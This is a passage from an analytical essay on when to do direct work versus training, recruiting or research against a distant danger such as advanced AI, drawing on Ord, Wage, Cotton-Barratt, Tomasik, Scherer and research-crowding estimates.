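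Nearly all of this result comes from assuming that foundations are worth 50 units in the later scenario. If that scenario is ten years away and the student spends four of those years studying, she would have to become about forty times as productive to reach 50 units. If foundations were worth only 4 units, twice as much as rushing, she should rush whenever the chance of early AGI was above 29%. Todd's range does include a fortyfold gain, but he was describing ten years of work in government, not a degree.

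That kind of career capital often comes from doing the work. Todd recalls that 80,000 Hours encouraged people to move into AI in about 2016, and says those who did are now often senior in nonprofits, research teams or governments, though he may be more likely to remember the ones who succeeded. He also thinks people can now move into many policy, operations and communications jobs within a couple of months, even without a background in AI. If three months of preparation doubles someone's output, they will get more done overall as long as more than six months remain, so the preparation makes sense in all of Todd's scenarios.

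*Rethink epistemic standards before giving that advice*, another forum post, objects that people recommend whole careers based on vague impressions and selected examples, when they should more often admit that they don't know. One person may have an unusually easy way to build career capital, while another may have a rare opportunity to do valuable direct work now.

Students can also decide each year whether to continue. The researcher who quit the German doctorate had planned from the start to reconsider it, and thinks many more people should leave theirs. A student who is free to leave only needs to consider whether the next year will make up for the time spent on it. If that year raises her output by 25%, that happens in a little over five years. Deciding yearly works less well when she needs the qualification itself, because a future professor may gain little from three years of a four-year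 doctorate.

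## Using labour now to gain more labour later

Training makes a worker's own hours more productive, while growth adds other people's hours. Ord describes three routes to growth in his essay for the Global Priorities Project, and they differ greatly in speed.

### Investment, fundraising and recruitment

Investing money is the slowest of these ways to gain labour. Ord expects money in a bank or the stock market to earn a few per cent a year after inflation, enough to buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. MacAskill uses higher figures. Shares in large American companies returned about 7% a year over the past century, which would multiply a sum by 7.5 in thirty years, though he expects lower returns in future. But wages also rise. If researchers' pay grows 2% a year faster than prices, money earning 5% a year after inflation will buy only 2.4 times as much of their labour after thirty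 years, which is close to Ord's estimate.

Fundraising can be faster. MacAskill's example is Giving What We Can, which he founded with Ord and which asks people to pledge at least 10% of their income to highly effective charities. Its lowest estimate was that each dollar it received led people to give $6 to the charities it recommended, and its best guess was $100 worth of value. These are the organisation's estimates of its own success, and even a sixfold return is a one-off gain unless some of the money goes back into fundraising. If each dollar raises six within a year, the fundraising budget grows only if it receives more than a sixth of the proceeds. If it receives a fifth, it grows by 20% a year.

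According to MacAskill, a significant share of the money did come back to Giving What We Can. But unlike an investor, a fundraiser doesn't control her returns, because they depend on what the new donors want. Their money helps against a distant danger only if they care about that danger or trust her judgement. The donors who are easiest to recruit also run out, so Ord expects fast growth from fundraising to last only a limited number of years.

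Recruitment, which Ord calls movement building, has the greatest potential because recruits can find more recruits. He thought an hour of early recruitment "could very well produce a hundred extra hours" of later labour. He gave no calculation, but the growing group of 100 people shows what would have to be true for his estimate to hold.

### The value of one early recruit

Suppose one more worker joins the group at the start, making it 1% larger. If she recruits at the same rate as everyone else, and her recruits do too, the group stays 1% larger for as long as it grows. Over T years, she and the people who join because of her add

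(e^(rT) − 1)/r

working years, where r is the continuous growth rate. Growth of 10% a year makes r about 0.095, so she adds about 173 working years over thirty years. She works thirty of these herself. The other 143 come from people she recruits, the people they recruit, and so on.

If recruiting someone takes 1.7 working years, each hour of recruiting produces about a hundred later hours of work, as Ord suggested. If that person never recruits anyone else, each hour produces only about 17.

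The calculation also assumes that members cause the group's growth. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *How valuable is movement growth?*, points out that people may join mainly because of outside events, such as political news or a new technology, in which case an extra member today has much less effect on later numbers. If recruiting by members causes growth of only 5% a year and outside events cause the rest, the extra worker adds about 68 working years instead of 173.

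No group can grow by 10% a year forever. Suppose only 1,000 people will ever be willing to join. The group reaches that number after about 24 years, and the extra worker adds about 94 working years. All of this gain comes before the group reaches 1,000 members, because afterwards it is the same size whether or not she joined at the start. Her joining only means that the group reaches its limit five to six weeks sooner.

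Cotton-Barratt calculates the gain by multiplying the time saved by the difference between the group's eventual and present sizes. If the group can grow to only 300 workers instead of 1,000, the extra worker adds 21 working years, fewer than the 30 she works herself, because someone else would later have filled her place.

The value of a recruit therefore depends heavily on how large the movement will eventually become, which nobody knows in advance. In Cotton-Barratt's example, a movement has 10,000 members and gains ten a day. One more recruit is worth 2.5 years of work if the movement will stop growing at 20,000 people, about 25 years if it will reach 100,000, and 2,500 years if it will reach ten million.

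Rapid early growth is weak evidence of how large a movement can become. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt wrote that the membership of Giving What We Can had roughly doubled each year. MacAskill put it at over 3,500 in about 2019, and by 2026 it was more than 10,000. If it had kept doubling every year, it would have grown from 3,500 to 10,000 in about 18 months. *responses and testimonies on ea growth* lists mixed evidence from 2015 to 2018 on the growth of effective altruism, the wider movement that Giving What We Can belongs to. For example, donations recorded in the movement's survey rose, but Google searches for the movement did not.

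Ord suggests treating growth that will soon plateau like self-improvement. His example is an organisation that raises $10,000 a year after costs, improves, and then raises $1 million a year. In the long run, the total it raises depends mainly on how many years it spends at the higher level. Similarly, if the group of 100 starts growing a year earlier, it spends one more year at its full size of 1,000 and one fewer at 100. This adds 900 working years, but the gain does not keep compounding.

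Ord warns that growing too fast can change a movement's core values or make it more likely to collapse. EA Forum's *Value of movement growth* describes one way those values could change, in which many newcomers slowly shift the whole movement towards their own priorities.

Fast recruiting can also limit how large a movement eventually becomes. Cotton-Barratt imagines a movement of 10,000 people that will grow to a million. A controversial stunt brings in 300 people at once but permanently puts off 1% of those who might have joined. The 300 recruits outnumber 1% of the current membership, which is only 100 people, but the movement will have 10,000 fewer members at its full size. Within twenty years of reaching that size, it will have lost more than twice as much work as it gained.

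### The haste consideration

In *The haste consideration*, a post on the 80,000 Hours blog, Wage (2012) argued that the next two years of an altruist's life may matter more than all the years after them. He thought that in less than two years, most people could persuade someone at least as effective as themselves to become an effective altruist and devote much of their life to doing good.

Wage then compares two ways an altruist could spend her life. She could do nothing altruistic for two years and then do as much good as she can for the rest of her life. Or she could spend the two years recruiting one person at least as effective as she is, and do nothing altruistic afterwards. If the recruit would otherwise have done nothing altruistic, the two years of recruiting do at least as much good as all her work in the first case.

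Many people object that she might recruit ten others during that lifetime. Wage replies that someone at least as effective as she is would then do something at least as good. This follows from his definition, but it makes the estimate of two years much harder to believe. If she would go on to recruit ten people, she has to find somebody within two years who will also recruit ten, or do something equally valuable.

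The argument supports recruiting more strongly than it supports recruiting early. Two years of recruiting might be worth a lifetime of work, but a person could do that recruiting at forty instead of twenty. If there is no deadline, someone recruited twenty years later can still work for a lifetime. Waiting loses something only if recruits would have used the extra time to recruit others, if the danger will cut their work short, or if the recruiter may lose interest or ability before starting.

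Ord made a similar distinction in a comment on Wage's post. Brian Tomasik quotes the comment in *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*. Ord thought it uncontroversial that recruiting could easily be the most important work at the start of a movement, and compared it to Google's founders hiring programmers instead of writing all the code themselves. But the case for haste depends on how the rate at which people join declines. If only four people are interested, someone might be able to persuade all four either early or later.

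Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, thinks there is much less need for haste because growth has a limit. In his example, wealth rises from 1 to 2 in the first period, then to 4 and 7, and eventually levels off at 50. Getting one period ahead raises the sum of wealth over all 23 periods by only 5.5%, from 884 to 933, although the return seems to be almost 100% during the early periods.

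Tomasik also considers a movement that grew by 50% a year from 1975. If early work were valued according to that growth, one activist's work in 1975 would have been worth as much as the work of almost 200,000 people in 2005. He finds this implausible except perhaps for a founder such as the philosopher Peter Singer, who helped start the modern animal-rights movement. He thinks that movement would probably have emerged in some form even without Singer, perhaps a few years later.

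This casts doubt on Wage's assumption that the recruit would otherwise have done nothing. If she would have joined five years later anyway, persuading her now adds five years of her work and whatever recruiting she does in that time, rather than a lifetime. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of people who already consider themselves almost members and only have to fill in a form. Someone who gets them to fill it in may seem an excellent recruiter, but Cotton-Barratt would divide the apparent gain by up to ten, because earlier work had mostly persuaded them.

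Recruits also leave, and if each has a 5% chance of leaving every year, the average recruit works for only about 15 of the next 30 years. Tomasik adds that most past social movements no longer exist, so an early recruit may do little more than make a movement peak and decline sooner. But a recruiter's own enthusiasm may fade too, which he counts as a reason for her to act while she still has it.

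The supply of interested people also affects how much an early recruiter can achieve. Zander Redwood, another commenter on Wage's post, expected the members who joined in the next couple of years to be the easiest to attract. If so, the first recruiters would get better results than later ones. But this doesn't make recruiting urgent, since someone who is easy to persuade this year may be just as easy to persuade next year.

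Wage concludes that spending several years at university without doing anything altruistic is a major drawback of a career. The LessWrong forum post *practical limits to giving now and the haste consideration* instead advises people who could still become much more capable to develop their talents first. Even on Wage's reasoning, study can be worthwhile. If a four-year degree would cut the time a student needs to recruit each person from six years to two, she would get her first recruit after six years either way, and every later one sooner.

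### When recruiting should give way to direct work

Some of the 173 working years that an early recruit adds have to go to direct work, because nobody reduces the risk if every recruit only recruits others. If recruiting each new member takes two working years, growing by 10% a year takes about a fifth of everyone's time and leaves about 140 of the 173 years for other work.

Recruiting stops being worthwhile when the danger is close. If it takes two working years to recruit someone, she has to do at least two years of direct work to make up for them, so she must join at least two years before the danger. If each recruit takes ten working years, the group should stop recruiting when ten years remain. Ben-Porath's simple model of study has the same rule, but there one worker's skill grows instead of the number of workers.

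Several objections to the haste consideration mean that recruiting should stop earlier. If half the people recruited would have joined anyway, gaining each additional person takes four working years instead of two, and recruiting should end when four years remain. If each recruit takes two working years to gain but needs four years of training before doing direct work, recruiting should end when six years remain. Departures matter most when each recruit takes a lot of work to gain. If each takes ten working years and 5% leave every year, the group should stop recruiting about 14 years before the danger. If 10% leave every year, the average recruit stays less than ten years, so recruiting always takes more work than it adds.

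A nearer deadline also makes each early recruit less valuable, even when recruiting is still worthwhile. The following figures are for the group of 100 growing by 10% a year.

| Years until the danger | Working years added by one extra worker now, with no ceiling | Working years added if the group stops at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 173 | 94 |
| 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 10 | 17 | 17 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
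| 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

At two working years per recruit and with no ceiling, an hour of recruiting produces about 86 later hours if the danger is thirty years away, but only about eight if it is ten years away. A ceiling of 1,000 reduces the thirty-year figure to 47. Ord's hundredfold estimate therefore depends on both a long horizon and continued growth.

If recruiting each person takes two years of work, the group should stop recruiting two years before the danger arrives. That leaves 28 years for recruiting if the danger is 30 years away, but only two if it is four years away. If the group expected the danger in 20 years and learns it will arrive in two, it should move its recruiters to direct work at once.

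A nearer deadline can still give those who do recruit more reason to hurry. Tomasik argues that if artificial general intelligence permanently fixes the values that shape the future, a movement's influence may depend on how much support it has when the technology arrives. Starting a year earlier would give the movement 10% more people by then if it is still growing by 10% a year, but no extra people if it has already levelled off.

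Biologists have studied a similar problem in insects such as bumblebees, whose colonies last one season. Workers enlarge the colony, but only the new queens and males it produces before the season ends can carry its line into the next year. Mitesser, Weissel and colleagues (2007) explain in *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* that, in the standard model, a colony does best to produce only workers at first and then switch abruptly to producing only queens and males. The best date to switch depends on the length of the season, how much each worker produces, and how quickly workers die.

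For one species of bee, Mitesser and colleagues estimate a season of 50 foraging days. Each worker can raise about 0.15 offspring a day, and 5% of workers die each day. A colony that produces only workers therefore grows by about 10% a day. On these figures, the switch comes about eight days before the season ends. If the season is shorter, the switch comes earlier by the same number of days.

Many real colonies, including those of this bee, produce workers and queens at the same time for a while. Mitesser and colleagues found that moderate variation in season length could not explain this overlap, because it made an earlier switch best but still an abrupt one. According to *Sex‐allocation conflict and sexual selection throughout the lifespan of eusocial colonies*, producing both at once can be best when a colony's output does not rise in proportion to its size.

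The number of new recruits seldom grows in proportion to the number of recruiters. Once most of the interested people have joined, ten times as many recruiters will not bring in ten times as many recruits. Some members should then move to direct work while others continue with the best remaining recruiting opportunities.

Direct work also attracts recruits, which is another reason to combine it with recruiting from the start. In his comment on Wage's post, Ord doubted that a movement whose members only recruited others would grow much, even if it promised to begin direct work later. He suggested that an organisation might persuade more people to join if it spent perhaps half its time on direct work. Cotton-Barratt thinks direct work is usually an inefficient way to recruit, but can become the best way when a movement has too little of it to show.

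He thought this was true of existential risk in 2015. Charities working on global poverty could already point to proven methods, but a shortage of credible direct work was holding back interest in existential risk. He therefore recommended projects that showed people could do something about the danger, even if other projects would have reduced it more in the short term. He expected direct work to usually be better than further growth in a mature movement.

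## Direct research that has to start early

A group that spends its early years recruiting relies on the recruits to do most of the direct work near the end. This plan fails if the recruits can't divide the work among themselves. Some work has serial depth, which means its steps must be done in order, as when builders must finish the structure of one storey before they start the next. Serial depth is the only one of Ord's five effects that makes early direct work valuable for its own results.

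### The longest chain of steps

Suppose a research programme needs 1,000 working years. If the work can be divided freely, 100 people can finish it in ten years. But if it includes five steps that each take three years and must be done in order, it will take at least fifteen years, even with 10,000 people. If the danger is thirty years away, the work has to begin within the next fifteen years.

Project planners call the longest chain of dependent steps the critical path. Extra workers speed up the programme only while the rest of the work takes longer than this chain. In this example, adding people stops helping at about 67.

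Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives a related limit. If nobody can divide a share s of a task, n workers are faster than one worker by a factor of

1/(s + (1 − s)/n)

The speed-up never exceeds 1/s, however large n is. If one person carries out all five steps, those steps take up 15 of the 1,000 working years, so s is 1.5% and the speed-up is at most about 67. The formula assumes that the divisible work and the chain cannot overlap. In that case, 100 people need fifteen years for the chain and nearly ten for the rest, so they must start by about year five.

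The chain uses very little labour. If the rest of the programme doesn't have to wait for it, one person can start in year fifteen and 197 others can do everything else in the last five years. In that case, serial depth is a reason for a few people to start early while most of the group continues preparatory work.

Research steps can also fail. Suppose each step has an even chance of succeeding, and each failure adds three years. The chain then takes 30 years on average instead of 15. If three teams attempt each step independently, at least one succeeds 87.5% of the time, and the average falls to about 17 years. This takes about 70% more labour than one team would. Extra people can shorten the chain by reducing repeats, but they can't bring it below 15 years.

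In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Fred Brooks observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the existing staff have to stop and train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. The same can happen in research. Suppose ten researchers have four months of work left when ten more people join. For three months the newcomers produce nothing and take up half of the original team's time. The enlarged team finishes about a week later than the original ten would have. If six months of work were left, it would finish about three weeks sooner.

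QSM's *Familiar Metric Management*, a series of articles by a software-estimation company, compares projects with large and small staffs. On mid-sized projects, large teams took 8.9 months on average and small teams took 9.1. The large teams also produced more defects and lost time fixing them. Managers may put more people on projects that are already in trouble, so the comparison could understate what extra staff achieve. QSM also estimates that effort is roughly inversely proportional to the fourth power of a project's duration, so finishing 10% sooner would take about 50% more effort. The company says this holds only over a range of about 30%, beyond which a project reaches its minimum time.

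### What it costs to hurry research

Software teams usually know that their product is possible, whereas researchers may not know which approach will work, or whether any will. The economist F. M. Scherer studied how this uncertainty affects the cost of speed. His retrospective paper, *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011), describes three ways to save time. A project can add people, though with diminishing returns. It can also begin one step before the previous step has yielded all its information, or try several approaches at once.

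In the chain of five steps, starting each step a year before the previous one ends reduces the total from fifteen years to eleven. But people then have to work with incomplete results and may have to redo some of the work.

For the third method, Scherer discusses an example by another economist, Richard Nelson. An air force wants a new fighter aircraft, and each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Tests then show whether the design is good, which has a 40% chance. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a poor one needs $100 million and 50 months. Nelson's figures give these averages:

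| Strategy | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two prototypes at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Five prototypes at once | $104 million | 42 months |
| Up to three prototypes, one after another | $80 million | 66 months |

Building two prototypes is cheaper and faster than building one, but beyond two, every further month saved costs money. No number of prototypes can bring development time below 40 months, because the air force has to test a design before it finishes developing it.

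*Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) models a harder problem, in which researchers have many possible approaches, each with a 5% chance of working. Sixty approaches give about a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. Researchers who run them all at once pay for all sixty, but those who spread the approaches evenly over several periods can stop after the first success. By Scherer's formula, they pay for an average of 36 approaches over two periods, 24 over six, and 20 over twenty-five.

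Most of the saving therefore comes from the first few rounds. If each trial takes a year, researchers who start six years before the deadline get about 90% of the saving they would get by starting 25 years before it. If each trial takes five years, six rounds take the whole thirty years. How early to start depends mainly on how long it takes to find out whether something works.

Scherer also calculated the cheapest way to schedule the sixty approaches over six periods, which is to run 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and then 17. Nearly two-thirds of the trials fall in the second half, even though the model does not assume that early trials are less well aimed. Waiting saves money because an early success would make the later trials unnecessary. But this schedule costs only 3.3% less than running ten in every period, which is a weak reason for delay. The case for working in sequence is stronger if early trials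 also teach researchers which approach to try next.

The more valuable the result, the more approaches it makes sense to try at once. In May 1942, American officials were supporting five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and they took four into production. Six months earlier, centrifuges had been one of the two most promising methods, but the officials cancelled the centrifuge plant in November 1942 because the method had proved intractable. If they had backed only centrifuges, they would have had to start again with another method.

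Evidence from ordinary industry is harder to interpret, since nobody can repeat a research project at a different speed under the same conditions. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, a study of twenty projects to build factories abroad with American technology, found that hurrying raised costs more when the project was large and when nobody had yet used the technology commercially. A programme against an unprecedented danger might well be large and rely on such new technology.

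The economist Mansfield (1988), in *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, surveyed 50 Japanese and 75 American firms and found that the Japanese firms developed new products faster and more cheaply. The American firms estimated the difference in time at 6%, and the Japanese firms estimated it at 18%. In a smaller sample of matched firms, however, the Japanese advantage seemed to exist only for products based on technology from outside the firm. The Japanese firms developed these in about 25% less time than products based on their own technology. The first people to work on a danger cannot save time this way, because nobody else has completed the first steps.

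### Whether AI safety needs decades of theory

Ord was less certain about serial depth than about the other effects he described. The examples he knew from the business literature covered a couple of years at most, and he couldn't say how many years before a danger such research should start. If two years is typical, serial depth hardly changes his advice for a danger thirty years away.

Another of Mansfield's surveys suggests that two years is too short. Among 100 firms in 1985, projects expected to last more than five years took about 38% of research and development spending in both countries. But a project may last that long because a firm assigns few people to it, rather than because its steps must be done in order. Even if those steps took five or ten years, a group could leave most direct work until the last third of a thirty-year period.

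Some people who work on AI safety think the chain is much longer. *A note about differential technological development*, a forum post, supposes that aligning an advanced AI takes 1,000 working years. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that can also be done at the same time, but each takes 25 years from start to finish. If the AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Anyone who brings it two years closer makes success impossible, even if they complete the first 900 years of work in exchange. The figures are invented, but the post argues that time really is the main constraint.

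According to the post, theoretical work takes a long time because researchers first need the right concepts. A field may have to train a new generation on a flawed version of its theory before anyone is both technically skilled enough to see what is wrong and young enough to think of an alternative. The post gives the history of mathematical analysis and quantum physics as examples. By contrast, many people can study the behaviour of existing AI systems in parallel.

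This history is suggestive, but the mathematicians and physicists had no deadline, and few of them worked on any one question. We can't infer from their slow progress how fast a larger and more urgent effort could have gone. The post's own figures also support only a small change of plan. If each of the four pieces needs one person at a time, four people have to start now, and everyone else can recruit or train for another twenty years.

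The replies to the post raise several objections:

- One commenter points out that all its examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering can go much faster with more people, as it does in wartime. The answer in the thread is that nobody yet knows what aligning an AI would involve, so there is no defined engineering problem to divide.
- Another thinks that practical methods without a complete theory may be good enough for AI of roughly human ability. Those systems could then help people align more capable ones.
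- A third argues that people reason badly without feedback from reality, so researchers will have to experiment.

If the second objection is correct, the work splits into several short chains of steps instead of one long one. The third objection keeps the single chain but makes its length depend on when researchers have suitable systems to experiment on. If they need systems that do not exist yet, they cannot start early, however many steps the work involves.

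TsviBT (2023), in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, thought that building AGI might also depend on a sequence of major insights, which extra researchers could hardly speed up, and gave a median arrival date of about 2075. On this view, the danger and the remedy are both slow to arrive, which leaves time for long projects. TsviBT worried that funders would neglect these projects. If funders all rank projects the same way, favouring those that would help within ten years, and each supports only the top few, a project that would help only in thirty years gets nothing, even if everyone thinks it deserves a small share.

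If AGI arrives by 2030, nobody can finish a 25-year chain of research, so the length of the chain is no longer a reason to start theoretical work. Researchers would need a shorter route, or governments and companies would have to delay the danger. TsviBT still advises people who can't help within five years to work on something that would help in twenty or fifty, in case there is time after all.

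AI systems that do research might shorten the chain, but only if they work faster, not just in greater numbers. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a forum essay, argues for trying very hard to automate this research, because people may need a great deal of it quickly. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an article for the research organisation Epoch AI, explains why numbers alone may not help. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements over several rounds. An accurate simulator would let them run more tests at once, and faster computer chips would shorten experiments whose calculations must run in sequence.

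*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a growing population of AI researchers could do the most divisible tasks first. The remaining tasks would then be harder to divide, so each additional researcher would speed up progress less.

In the earlier example, AI systems are available for two years before a danger and do five years' work in each. They can finish a chain of steps that would take people nine years only if they complete every step five times as fast as people do. If they instead do five times as many things at once at human speed, they get only two years along the chain. Short tests, like those in Chen and colleagues' alignment experiments, would hardly delay these systems, but other tests take years and can't be shortened. Testing whether a sealed refuge can support a community for ten years takes ten years, whoever designs it. People have to start such work early,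 even if they expect AI systems to be excellent researchers later.

### Early research done for its side effects

Ord justifies all his exceptions for early direct research by its side effects, such as academic standing and new recruits. The reader who replied to him in July 2014 added that a group that does interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while a group that only talks about it attracts people who like to talk. Cotton-Barratt makes the related point that direct work helps persuade outsiders by showing that members believe in the cause enough to act on it.

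Almost any researcher can claim that her project teaches something or impresses somebody, so it helps to work out how much these side effects would have to be worth. If, as in the earlier figures, an hour of early research is worth 0.09 of a late hour and an hour of recruiting is worth 0.5, the research needs side effects worth at least 0.41, or more than four-fifths of its total value, to match the recruiting.

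Researchers should choose a project that depends so heavily on its side effects for those effects. A group that wants to learn whether a danger is credible should pick the question whose answer would most change its plans, even if another question is more likely to lead to a remedy. A group that wants academic standing may have to pick a problem that professors already respect, which may have little to do with the danger. Researchers who can't name a decision that their results might change, or the people they might attract, have little reason to expect such large side effects.

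The side effects also diminish. The first serious study of a danger may show that it deserves attention, but the tenth is unlikely to add much to that case. In the earlier example, two researchers out of ten were enough to find out which danger was real. A movement may need a larger share of direct work to attract recruits, perhaps the half that Ord once suggested. Both figures are rough guides. But if the right share is between a fifth and a half, direct work is a substantial part of a young group's effort, and Ord's rule is about increasing that share later rather than starting from nothing.

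The 2014 reader gave another reason for early direct work that doesn't rely on side effects. The movement might disband, or the worker might lose interest, so it can be good to use her labour while it is available. This makes preparation less valuable, because it helps only if someone is still there to use it. Suppose an hour of training today would add the equivalent of half an hour of direct work in thirty years. If 5% of members leave each year, she has about a 21% chance of still being there, so the training is worth about 0.11 of a late hour on average, slightly more than the 0.09 from doing research now. If 10% leave each year, the training is worth about 0.02, and she would do better to start the research today.

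## How diminishing returns spread work over time

Each additional hour of direct work in a given year usually adds less than the one before, though the comparisons so far have mostly treated every hour as equally valuable. Returns diminish for two reasons, which affect the timing of work differently.

One source of diminishing returns is crowding, in which people working at the same time get in each other's way or unknowingly duplicate each other's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four AI agents that shared notes while rewriting an XML parser (a program that reads structured text) in assembly language. Two of them started from the same version, chose the same next improvement and submitted nearly identical changes two minutes apart. Both changes raised the score from 8.42 to 8.74, so the second gained nothing beyond the first. If the second agent had started later, it could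 have built on the first agent's result.

The other reason is depletion. People take the easy results first, so later ones need more work even if only one person works at a time. J. W. Scannell, writing for the OECD, reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. It has risen modestly since, partly because companies have turned to rarer diseases. Crowding may explain some of the fall, since the industry was also spending much more each year.

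Economists who study growth give each effect its own term. In the standard equation, as set out by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, technology A improves at the rate

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

I is the amount of research under way at that moment, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures crowding. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and if λ is lower, the rate less than doubles. The exponent β measures depletion, or how much past progress slows further progress.

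Only crowding is by itself a reason to spread work over time. For example, 100 working years of research on one problem could come from 100 people working for one year or ten people working for ten years. If there is depletion but no crowding, both groups get the same results. If there is crowding but no depletion, and a year's results are proportional to the square root of the number of people, the 100 people produce 10 units in one year, while the ten produce about 3.2 units a year, or 32 in total.

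### The equal-value rule

A group that can move direct work between periods should do so until the last hour of work in each period is worth the same. If the last hour this decade is worth less than the last hour next decade, the group gains by moving an hour from this decade to the next. Because returns diminish, each hour moved raises the value of the last hour this decade and lowers the value of the last hour next decade, until the two are equal.

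Let x₁ be the amount of early work and x₂ the amount of late work, with a fixed total, and let f(x) be the results of x units of work in one period. If late work is ten times as well aimed, the group should maximise f(x₁) + 10f(x₂). The best split satisfies

f′(x₁) = 10f′(x₂)

where f′ is the value of the last unit before allowing for aim. The answer depends on how quickly returns diminish.

| Returns within a period | f(x) | f′(x) | Early work to late work |
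|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | x | 1 | All late |
| Square root | √x | 1/(2√x) | 1 to 100 |
| Logarithmic | ln x | 1/x | 1 to 10 |

With constant returns, the two sides can never be equal, because a late unit is always worth ten times as much as an early one.

In the square-root case, the best split of 101 units of work puts a small amount early and gives a value of 101. Leaving all the work until late gives 100.5, and dividing it equally gives only about 78. So if returns follow a square root and early work is this badly aimed, a group loses almost nothing by doing no early direct work.

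The logarithmic case needs a correction. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the formula makes the first unit of work in any period infinitely valuable, however badly aimed it is. Using ln(1 + x/k) instead removes this problem, where k is roughly the amount of work at which crowding begins to matter. The last unit is then worth 1/(k + x), and the rule becomes

x₂ = 10x₁ + 9k

The group should do early direct work only if it has more than 9k units to allocate. If k is 10 and the group has 100 units, it should do about one unit early and 99 late. With 1,000 units, it should do about 83 early and 917 late, which is close to the original ratio of 1 to 10.

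A group that delays direct work has to use the early hours for something else, such as recruiting. If each hour of recruiting brings in half an hour of late work, the tenfold advantage of waiting shrinks to fivefold. The best split is then 1 to 5 with logarithmic returns and 1 to 25 with square-root returns. If each hour of recruiting brings in ten late hours, the advantage becomes a hundredfold, and the splits become 1 to 100 and 1 to 10,000.

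### How crowded research is

Economists call crowding in research the "stepping on toes" effect, and their estimates of λ vary widely. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the published estimates and found an average of about 0.2. At that value, doubling the number of researchers increases output by only 15%. But estimates tended to be higher when economists measured research by labour, which is the relevant measure here. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias.

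*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of 3/4, following the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues. This value is an assumption rather than a measurement. With a λ of 3/4, doubling the number of researchers increases output by 68%.

λ is hard to measure because research effort and technology usually grow together. Slow progress despite many more researchers could come from strong crowding or strong depletion. For the US economy from 1930 to 2015, Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.1 without crowding and 2.4 if λ is 3/4. Erdil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between research effort and productivity in the American data, so 67 annual observations were about as informative about λ as three independent ones. They estimated λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, so they could not rule out that extra research had no effect.

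They did better with Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers' effort varied more independently of its progress. They estimated λ at 0.39 (standard error 0.08). However, they measured effort by the number of tests developers ran each day rather than the number of people, and developers may have run more tests when progress looked promising.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models crowding and depletion separately in AI research. But it proposes measuring the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort, which still gives only the combined effect of crowding and depletion.

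The best schedule depends heavily on λ, which is uncertain. The table below assumes that the relevance factor grows by 8% a year, from 0.1 to 1 over thirty years, and that each hour of direct work a group gives up now allows one more hour later.

| λ | Extra results from doubling the workers | Direct work in years 1–10 | Years 11–20 | Years 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 10% | 25% | 65% |
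| 0.39 | 31% | 6% | 21% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 4% | 17% | 79% |
| 0.75 | 68% | 0.2% | 4% | 95% |

A group that grows by 10% a year and always keeps the same share of its members on direct work will do about 10%, 25% and 65% of that work in the three decades. This is almost exactly the best schedule for a λ of 0.2. If research is as crowded as the average estimate implies, the group's growth already puts enough work in later years, and the share doing direct work hardly needs to change. If λ is 0.75, direct work should grow by about 36% a year, so nearly everyone should do preparatory work at first. The same is true at lower values of λ if an hour of early recruiting brings in many hours of work later.

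Crowding also changes the choice for an individual worker. The example group has 100 members now and will have nearly 1,600 in the thirtieth year. If λ is 0.2 and the share of members doing direct work stays the same, one more person doing it adds about nine times as much now as she would then, before allowing for how well the work is aimed. This advantage almost cancels a relevance factor of 0.1. If λ is 0.75, she adds only twice as much now, so with the same relevance factor her direct work is still worth five times as much later.

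None of these estimates comes from work on existential risk. A group of 100 may easily avoid duplicating work because its members know what the others are doing, but even a small group can be crowded if everyone takes up the same fashionable problem.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Depletion raises the question of how much one more year of work will add to the total work ever done on a problem. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* answers it for problems so unfamiliar that nobody can guess their difficulty to within a factor of ten. As a rough test, a problem qualifies if its difficulty has no more than a 30% chance of lying between any given number and ten times that number.

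The model assumes that people solve the problem completely once they have done D units of work, and not at all before then. They don't know D, so they treat each power of ten within some range as equally likely. If the range runs from a to b, the chance that a total of x units will be enough is

P(x) = ln(x/a)/ln(b/a)

For example, a safety problem might need anywhere between 10 and 100,000 working years. The chance of solving it is then 25% with 100 years of work, 50% with 1,000 and 75% with 10,000. Each doubling of the total adds about 7.5 percentage points. One further year adds

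dP/dx = 1/(x × ln(b/a))

which is about one chance in 9,200 when the total is 1,000 years, and one in 92,000 when it is 10,000. The value of an extra year is therefore proportional to 1/x.

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) applies this result to existential risk. In its model, x is the total years of work, past and future, that people will have done by the time they need the solution. An extra year of work now puts everyone who follows one year ahead, so the final total is x + 1 instead of x. This changes the outcome only if the problem needs more than x years of work but no more than x + 1. An extra year of work at the end makes the same difference.

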